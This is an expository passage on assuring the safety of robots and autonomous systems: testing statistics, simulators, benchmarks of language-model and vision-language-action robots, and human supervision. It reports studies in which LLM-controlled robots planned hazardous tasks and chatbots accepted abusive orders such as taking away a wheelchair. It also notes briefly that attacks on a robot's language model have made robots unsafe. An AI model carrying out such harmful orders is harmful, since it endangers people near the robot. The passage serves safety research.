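All of these methods depend on information about the world that may be wrong. The Simplex monitor needs the robot's position, the barrier function needs the distance to the shelf, the governor needs the identity of the target, and the consequence engine needs the location of the hole. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, if a failed navigation unit gave Auto GCAS the wrong orientation, the system's recovery manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The engineers therefore added checks for failed components. Run-time monitors commonly also check for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. Such checks can catch a sensor that has stopped working or that reports an impossible speed. They are much less help when a reading is plausible but false, such as a laser scan that passes through a glass door or an image of a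 farmer labelled as a fighter.

A proof cannot reveal a requirement that nobody has written down. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They required that the system not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. They had to know already that pulling up sharply while connected to a tanker is dangerous, because they could not have learned it from a proof about avoiding the ground. Requirements can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies on the other side, and the engineers have to decide this before they can state what they want to prove.

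## How much testing would show that a robot is safe

Engineers estimate how often a robot fails by running it and counting its failures. A very safe robot may not fail at all during testing, so they need to know how confident a test without failures should make them that the robot is safe.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a robot has the same probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The probability that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

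$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

If the delivery robot crosses 300 roads without incident, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the robot's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what was already known about the robot. The test is also poor at separating good robots from very good ones, since a robot that fails once in 400 crossings would pass it nearly half the time.

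The calculation assumes that the test crossings are independent. Three hundred crossings of one quiet road on one morning are not, because whatever made the first crossing easy probably made the others easy too. The failure rate must also stay constant, which rules out changing the software halfway. The crossings must be a fair sample of those the robot will face in use, and someone must notice every failure. Testers also must not keep restarting the count after failures until they get a clean run, because even a poor robot will eventually produce one.

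### Aircraft, cars and weapons

Aviation's usual target is at most one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ flying hours. Showing this by testing would take about $3 \times 10^9$ hours without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96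 people would die. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

A larger fleet would cover the required miles much faster. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a company with that many cars on the road has already released them, so the public is bearing the risk that the tests were supposed to measure. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release therefore still holds for deaths. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so crash rates from driverless fleets can be informative after a few million miles,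 long before death rates are.

Showing that a weapon's target recogniser misidentifies fewer than 1 target in 1,000 takes about 3,000 representative trials without an error, which looks easier than testing an aircraft or a car. But the trials must be independent, and 100 video frames from each of 30 flights are not 3,000 independent trials. If the frames from one flight tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 30, and an error-free result shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. If only 300 of the 3,000 trials involve ambulances, the error rate for ambulances could be as high as 1%.

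An error rate of one in 1,000 may also be too high. If a loitering munition with that error rate examined 500 vehicles in one flight, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of misidentifying at least one.

### Why testing cannot show very low software failure rates

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates below about $10^{-7}$ per hour. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

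Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed bugs as they appeared and extrapolated the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take more than 300,000 years.

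Another shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and a voting component takes the majority answer. If each version errs once in a million runs and the errors are independent, two versions will err together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different teams may misread a specification in the same way. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

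For more reliable programs, testing cannot settle whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could disprove independence but never confirm it for software this reliable.

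Their argument about test time does not depend on how the software works, so it applies to learned controllers as well as handwritten programs. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to about 16 months. Few robots qualify, because their sensors usually supply many readings every second.

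Statistical testing is still useful for less demanding targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its top integrity level but recognises that this testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

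### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Test results are rarely the only evidence about a robot. Engineers may also have verified its emergency stop or studied similar machines. Bayesian methods use such evidence to set an initial probability that the robot is safe, then revise it as test results arrive. The initial probability is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a conservative method that requires only a few beliefs from an assessor and makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

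Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability belongs to a car that is only just more dangerous than a human driver. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is no lower than

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n},$$

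where $\theta$ is the initial confidence of 0.9, $\epsilon$ is the very low death rate and $p$ is the human one. Raising 90% confidence to 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. A distance of 69 million miles is enough. The very safe car would almost certainly complete it without a death, while the other car would have about a 47% chance of doing so.

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But if the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The reduction comes from the initial belief, so the assessor needs a good reason for holding it. Zhao and colleagues suggest verifying a simple safety subsystem and checking how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of safety faults. That is plausible for a basic monitor that stops a car, but harder for a neural network that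 recognises pedestrians, because there are fewer long records of comparable systems.

Under this method, one death would also increase the total distance needed for the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement would rise only from 275 million to about 435 million. This is because, under the least favourable interpretation, the assessor was 90% confident that the car would almost never kill anyone, and a death is strong evidence against that belief.

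Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that a log that doesn't record which type of failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In one example, accounting for the two types meant that a thousand times as many successes were needed to offset a single failure. Under weaker assumptions about how rare each type could be, no number of successes was enough.

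They also examined the case where the assessor is unsure that trials are independent. In their example, guaranteed confidence first rises as the failure-free run gets longer, then falls toward zero. A very long run may mean only that the car has stayed in easy conditions, where even an unreliable monitor would rarely fail. This is a worst-case result, and the decline starts later if the assessor has less doubt about independence.

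### When the count restarts

A software update can fix a known fault and introduce a new one that testers have had no chance to find. The strict response is to set $n$ back to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different version. That would be excessive if the update changed only the colour of a display, so assessors need a way to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then moves to a new city or receives new software. An assessor who is certain that the change made the car no more dangerous needs no further miles to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million more. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the original car met its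 ambitious safety goal, but has only the weaker belief that the changed car is probably no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) warns that even a change of season can make earlier evidence less representative. Driving in autumn and winter may not represent driving in spring and summer, because the car's exposure to hazards differs. The paper proposes a conservative Bayesian method for combining evidence from before and after such a change, so that less new evidence is required.

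Developers may be able to preserve more of the old evidence by leaving a simple safety monitor unchanged while they update everything else. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if the monitor prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant. The rate might still change, because new driving software can get the car into situations that the monitor handles badly.

An enemy's new decoy is a harder case because it is designed to make the weapon fail, whereas people moving a car to another city may reasonably believe that the roads are no more dangerous. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the old record guarantees no confidence if an assessor starts with 90% confidence in the original system and has 10% confidence or less that the new conditions are no worse. Testers would need about 3,000 new error-free trials with the decoy to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for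 it. If the recogniser fails and the developers retrain it, they also need to test the new version on ordinary targets, and the enemy can build another decoy in the meantime.

### Scenarios and simulators

Nothing dangerous happens on most miles of road, so scenario-based testing saves time by concentrating on difficult situations. Suppose a cyclist runs a red light in front of a self-driving car once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the cyclist in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters. That makes one collision every 100 million miles. Meeting 3,000 of these cyclists on the road would take about 300 million miles, but engineers can stage 3,000 encounters on a test track or in a simulator.

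If scenario $i$ occurs $w_i$ times per mile and the car fails in it with probability $p_i$, the total failure rate per mile is

$$\sum_i w_i p_i.$$

This estimate is too low if the engineers omit a dangerous scenario or underestimate how often one occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario-based testing still lacks firm answers about when to stop testing and how much risk remains. In its analysis, neither scenario-based nor mile-based testing is always better. Testing a car by driving it for many miles in ordinary traffic is inefficient, but it can expose the car to hazards that the engineers did not think to include in their scenarios.

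In simulation, engineers can stage crashes without hurting anyone and repeat them with different weather or lighting. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The value of the simulated miles depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving golf cart on a virtual road and in a laboratory, where the real cart ran on rollers in front of a panel with a picture of a car. They found several problems in the laboratory that had not appeared in the virtual tests. The cart's image-recognition software often labelled the panel a bed. After a single command to brake, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.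 Its laser scanner failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot.

The virtual tests were also not repeatable, because their timing varied from run to run. If the cart behaved differently after a software change, the change might not have been the cause. The laboratory was also unrealistic. The researchers thought the software probably classified the printed car as a bed because of the blank white space around it, which a real car would not have. So when a simulator and a physical test disagree, engineers still have to work out which one is misleading.

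To validate a simulator, engineers run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and compare the results. The 3/n bound also applies to this comparison. If the pass-or-fail results match in all of 300 representative pairs of trials, they might still differ up to 1% of the time. The robot's real failure rate could be as high as its simulated rate plus this rate of mismatch, so even after a million simulated runs without a failure, the real rate could still be about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 real trials, as many as the engineers would have needed without a simulator.

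Engineers can learn more about how well a simulator matches reality by comparing detailed measurements, such as the distance at which a scanner detects a pedestrian, than by comparing only passes and failures. They still need an argument that the match extends to scenarios they have not tested in reality. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* gives an example of formal reasoning about whether simulated and real results agree, and calls it a first step. Engineers who use this reasoning would still have to measure the difference between simulated and real results for each robot and simulator.

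Evidence from real roads can depend on simulation as well. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers simulate what would have happened, using data recorded before the intervention. They caution that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive, so engineers can be unsure whether to count an intervention as a success or a failure.

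## Experiments on robots run by learned models

In an experiment, researchers give a robot, or the model that controls it, a dangerous instruction or a hazardous scene and record the response. Long test runs, by contrast, measure how often a robot fails in ordinary use. Experiments matter most when a neural network chooses the robot's actions, because engineers cannot predict what the robot will do by reading its software.

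### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Suppose a household robot receives the instruction "put the knife in the drawer". The network converts the image and the words into lists of numbers and combines them with readings from the robot's joints. It then computes a small movement, perhaps two centimetres forward and one down with the gripper open. The robot moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats several times a second. In some models, designers divide each direction of movement into a few hundred steps and give each step its own code, so the network can predict the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

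Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks, often under a person's remote control. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until the robot's movements resemble the recorded ones. If the operators always kept a blade away from bystanders, the network may learn to do the same, but no one has written this down as a rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeVLA* that the usual training methods have no explicit mechanism for enforcing safety constraints.

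The safety agent in Safe-ROS had a single plan, which an inspector could read and a model checker could verify. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no line of code about knives for an inspector to read. An inspector can test the robot, or a simulated copy of it, in a room with a knife and a person, but the result may not hold for a different knife or room.

In other robots, a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, writes a plan in words, such as "find vase" and "pick up vase". Separate software then carries out each step. These planners are easier to test because researchers can read the plan before the robot moves.

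### Hazardous instructions

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLM planners would refuse dangerous housework. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 750 tasks for a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous, and checked the tasks by hand. Of the hazardous tasks, 300 were explicit orders, such as breaking a vase. The researchers paired these with 300 safe tasks of similar length to tell cautious planners from incompetent ones. They then ran nine published planner designs, all with GPT-4 as the language model.

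The most cautious design refused 10% of the explicit orders, and most designs refused none. The most dangerous design wrote workable plans for 69% of those orders. Another completed only 16%, mainly because it planned badly.

To separate caution from incompetence, the researchers treated a planner's success rate on safe tasks, $s$, as a measure of its skill. They assumed that the planner recognises the danger in some fraction $a$ of the hazardous tasks it does not refuse, and deliberately fails them. Its success rate on all the hazardous tasks it does not refuse should therefore be $s(1-a)$. A planner that completed 60% of safe tasks and 45% of these hazardous ones would have an $a$ of 25%, and would have failed deliberately on 15% of the hazardous ones. By this estimate, refusals and deliberate failures together accounted for no more than about a quarter of any design's responses. Ordinary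 planning failures were more common, so improving a planner's skill could well make it more dangerous.

The 10% figure does not predict how often a home robot would hurt someone. The researchers left all mention of safety out of the planners' instructions, which a manufacturer would be unlikely to do, and an owner might have a good reason for wanting a vase broken. The simulator also could not represent some conditions, such as a wet floor, so GPT-4 judged from the written plan whether some tasks would have succeeded. People who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with about 90% of them.

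Planners were less likely to refuse a hazardous order when it named a specific action. Yin and colleagues wrote 100 further hazards in four versions each, from a general purpose such as "causing an explosion hazard" to a specific action such as microwaving eggs. The most cautious design refused 48% of the most general versions but only 19% of the most specific ones. People usually name the action when they give a robot an order, so they are likely to use the wording that planners refused least.

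*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness with more serious requests. The researchers told each of four chatbots available in December 2023 that it controlled a robot, then had it rate 31 harmful tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. All four rejected the phrase "sexual predation", but two accepted an order to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one task, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, away from its user.

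The researchers consider a model unsafe for general use on a robot after a single such failure, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in an early test. This is a sensible rule for rejecting a model, and one run per question is enough to apply it, but it does not give a failure rate. Even with a perfect score on 31 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be almost 10%, and that limit would hold only if the tasks were a random sample of what people ask robots to do. The results also depended on what the researchers asked. About a fifth of the answers were wrong when they asked for ratings of difficulty alone, compared with about an eighth when they asked about acceptability too.

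In separate tests, Azeem and colleagues measured how two language models completed sentences about people. For a security robot, Mistral 7B gave a probability of at least 70% to the answer "high risk" when the person was Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described only as "mute". Even if a manufacturer withheld such descriptions from the model, they might still reach it through conversation or image recognition. A robot acting on the model's answers might call the police on someone or decide whom to rescue first.

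These models are old, but Yin and colleagues later added Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. It did much better than the others on long tasks with a hidden risk, such as cooking a potato and remembering to turn off the stove, and only slightly better on openly hazardous orders. They also had GPT-4 inspect each step of a plan before the robot carried it out. This blocked some dangerous orders, but it also stopped many safe ones and made almost no difference on the long tasks.

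People can also manipulate robots deliberately, and researchers have already made commercial robots behave unsafely by attacking the language models that control them.

### Recognising danger

A planner might carry out a dangerous order because it does not recognise the danger, or it might recognise the danger and proceed anyway. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mainly test recognition. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, built from hospital injury reports and from pictures of homes and offices. An image generator added hazards to the pictures, such as a chainsaw on a table or a small child beside the robot. A model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable in that situation, and the researchers compared many of its answers with human judgements.

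The models also received "constitutions", which are lists of rules in plain English. In the best result with a constitution, the answers matched the reference answers 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people. An inspector can read and correct these rules more easily than a network's weights. But the model still has to work out what a rule means in a particular kitchen, and even in the best result it got about one case in six wrong. An inspector therefore has to test the robot to find out how often it follows the rules.

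*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, six months later. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos of accidents about to happen, and 164 images with a physical limit the robot must respect. For example, the robot needs both arms to lift anything over 10 kilograms and must not lift anything over 20.

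On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on video, by 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for Gemini. Pointing at objects while respecting a physical limit was harder still. The best model broke the limit in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower.

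A model can also recognise a danger too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury differed from human raters' by an average of 0.75 seconds. The delivery robot from earlier sections travels about 1.1 metres in that time, which is more than its total stopping distance on a dry pavement. If the estimate is that late, even a correct warning will not prevent the injury.

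Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the benchmark's scenarios, and another Google model generated the videos. People supplied the correct answers, but Gemini may still have had an advantage on material that its own family of models produced. The scores are also dated, because Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025, which developers have since replaced. The models did better when they were allowed more computation before answering, and extra training on such questions produced versions that outperformed every leading model in the study.

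A rising score may therefore mean that a robot is safer, or that its developer trained it on similar questions. Google trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on ASIMOV questions and then evaluated them on the same benchmark, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a technical report on the company's robot models. The reported score measures how often a model's answers match human assessments, and a robot that answers correctly can still drop a pan of boiling water. Google does not rely on these answers alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including separate low-level systems that avoid collisions.

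*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a simulated benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the agents recognised a hazard but did not plan safely.

### Training for safety

Zhang and colleagues tried to build safety into the training of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. They simulated a mobile robot with an arm in 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes, where it had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. They counted five kinds of violation: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting obstacles that had passed out of view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

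In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. SafeVLA adds a cost, which is 1 for each step with a violation and 0 otherwise. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost and $b$ is the permitted total, a simplified form of the training problem is

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \leq b.$$

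The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many runs. During training, the penalty for violations increases while their average level is too high, until the robot scores higher by avoiding them than by finishing more tasks.

The researchers compared the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning mainly to improve task performance.

| Task | FLaRe: cost | SafeVLA: cost | FLaRe: success | SafeVLA: success |
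|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and pick up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58%, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. However, SafeVLA's constraint is much weaker than a control barrier function, because it limits only the average cost per run rather than every command. With a limit of 1, a robot could complete 99 runs without a violation, spend 100 steps of the next run pressing against a hot stove, and still comply. A brush against a door frame also adds as much to the cost as a hand on exposed wiring.

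Zhang and colleagues report that the safer behaviour held up under changes that were absent from training. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), however, this kind of training often leaves some violations or makes a robot too cautious. Its method learns to estimate the region of states from which the robot can recover. The robot pursues its task inside that region and concentrates on recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports an average reduction of 57% in safety cost and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's. The region resembles the safe set in a Simplex design, but its safety is not proven because a network estimates it from images.

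Newer benchmarks make it easier to compare many models. On older ones, a robot could knock over a glass on its way to the sink and still score a success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety measurements to two such benchmarks and evaluates 24 models or model versions. One of them, π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, completed 85.0% of runs safely on one set of tasks. After the researchers trained it to prefer safe runs to unsafe ones, the figure rose to 90.8%. About one run in eleven was still unsafe, although the unsafe act might be no worse than nudging a bowl.

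The same model can score far lower on other tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* gives π0.5 a safety rate of 85.0% before extra training, whereas *VLSA* (2025) found that it avoided collisions in only 18.7% of runs on tasks with obstacles. Adding a separate safety layer that overrides unsafe movements, similar to the monitors described earlier, raised that figure to 77.9%. These percentages depend partly on how crowded the scenes are and what the researchers count as unsafe, so a safety case could use them only for a home that resembles the benchmark.

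More safety training does not always help. *VLA-Stem* (2026) trained simulated robot arms on examples of avoiding obstacles, and performance peaked at 1,500 examples and declined at 2,000. The study also compared two added safety mechanisms, both of which received the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator. A physical robot would have to estimate those positions from its sensors, sometimes incorrectly.

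Trials on physical robots would expose such errors, along with slipping grippers, blurred images and delayed commands. But these trials are slow, and researchers cannot put a child next to a robot with a chainsaw. A reasonable compromise is to use simulation to find dangerous situations and then stage some of them with a physical robot and a dummy. Developers would need to repeat those trials after retraining the network.

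### Perception under changed conditions

A robot that has learned not to hit people must still detect them. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 base scenarios and varies the scene, the instruction and the visual input separately. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) also includes visual disturbances, as well as people close to the robot. Both benchmarks test general-purpose VLAs, so a good score on either would not show how often a car misses a pedestrian in fog or a munition mistakes a bus for a military lorry.

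Software also recognizes some groups of people less reliably than others. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. They also describe an earlier experiment by Hundt and others, in which a robot's image-matching software identified Black people as "human" less often than it did people of other races.

An average detection rate can hide such differences. Suppose a car's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 50 in fog, and 2% of encounters happen in fog. Overall it misses about 1.4 in 1,000, close to the clear-weather rate, but it is 20 times as likely to miss a pedestrian in fog as in clear weather. The operator can exclude fog from the operational design domain if the car can detect fog forming and has somewhere safe to stop. But the operator cannot exclude children from a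 town, so developers need to measure the miss rate for children separately and, if it is too high, reduce the car's speed or add other sensors.

A car that mistakes a shadow for a person brakes needlessly, but a weapon that mistakes a bus for a military lorry may kill the passengers. The car should therefore react to weak evidence of a person, while the weapon should attack only on strong evidence of a target. If the weapon is also supposed to call off an attack when civilians are nearby, it must respond to weak evidence of them. Rain, smoke or a tarpaulin can hide even weak signs of people, and a detector that misses children more often than adults would give children less protection, although they need it most.

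An army can disguise a military lorry as a civilian one, which makes it harder for an autonomous weapon to tell them apart. If the weapon's developers retrain its recogniser to detect the disguise, it may start to classify real civilian lorries as targets. A higher detection rate for disguised lorries would therefore not by itself show that the weapon had become safer.

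## Experiments on human supervision

When engineers cannot prove that a robot is safe, or test it for long enough, they often assign a person to stop it if necessary. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver on board, and US policy requires autonomous weapons to allow human judgment over the use of force. Both assume that a machine is safer when a person can intervene. Researchers can test part of this assumption by giving people a machine that encounters situations it cannot handle, or an adviser that makes mistakes, and recording what they do.

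### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC's three conditions are awareness, time and a means of intervening. To meet them, someone watching a delivery robot through its camera must notice that it is about to roll into a cyclist's path, and her stop command must reach the wheels before the robot enters that path.

All three conditions must hold at once. If each held on 95% of occasions, independently of the others, all three would hold on only 86%. In practice they can fail together, because jamming that blocks the stop command may also cut off the video.

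Awareness includes knowing what the machine will do next. A supervisor who sees a car approaching a red light has to judge whether it is about to brake. She may be too late if she waits until it clearly won't, but if she brakes whenever she is in doubt, she is more or less driving the car herself.

Suppose a remotely supervised vehicle travels at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour. The radio link adds a delay of 0.5 seconds and the supervisor takes 2.5 seconds to react. Before her command takes effect, the vehicle travels

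$$15 \times (0.5 + 2.5) = 45 \text{ metres}.$$

Braking at 5 metres per second squared adds 22.5 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the vehicle reaches her at full speed. At 5 metres per second, it would stop within 17.5 metres.

Air defence can leave operators even less time. If a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the ship must fire before the missile comes within 3 kilometres, there are 10 seconds in which to act. If the system spends four of them tracking and classifying the object, the operator has six seconds to decide whether it is a friendly aircraft, which is harder than deciding to press a brake. A missile flying at 900 metres per second would cross the same 3 kilometres in 3.3 seconds, before the system had finished classifying it. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before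 operators could deactivate the systems, as happened with American Patriot batteries in 2003. Switching the system off is also dangerous if the object is a missile.

### Taking back control of a car

The largest body of evidence on human intervention comes from studies of cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a film while the car drives. An alarm then sounds, for example because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane, and the researchers measure how long the person takes to brake or steer.

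*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, so the 2.5 seconds in the example above is realistic. But the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range reflects how much time people had. In one study, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after seeing a red stop sign, while drivers given a 60-second countdown in another study took almost 20 seconds.

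Comparisons within the same study are more informative, because they change one condition and keep the others fixed.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
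| Audible alarm, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible alarms each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of using a handheld device is better supported. At 15 metres per second, using one adds 20 metres to the distance travelled before the driver responds. Looking at a mounted screen causes a much smaller delay, perhaps because the driver's hands are free.

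Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. If individual response times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 100 would take more than 7 seconds. The car would travel 105 metres in those 7 seconds. The true tail may be longer, because the averages left out drivers who never reacted.

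Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time to take over, or a heavy mental workload, responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. Researchers have no standard measure of take-over quality, which makes these results hard to combine. Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds to take over and that 10 seconds seemed adequate, but Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time based on their own data.

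Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. People may respond less urgently in a simulator because they cannot get hurt, but they may also be more alert than ordinary drivers because they suspect that something is about to happen. The results are therefore more reliable for judging whether something, such as holding a phone, slows or speeds up a driver's response than for judging exactly how much.

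### Trusting a machine too much or too little

A supervisor with plenty of time can still make the wrong decision by relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some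 advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and half of all the advice was wrong.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits. However, these figures measure how often people switched, whether or not the advice was right, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better judgement.

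The participants were also poor at the task. In untimed practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing can reasonably accept advice from a well-tested system, so the experiment gives limited evidence about skilled operators. Horowitz and Kahn suggest repeating it with national security professionals and with other military tasks.

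People followed bad advice much more often when they had no way to check it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people imagined controlling an armed drone. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot, which told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

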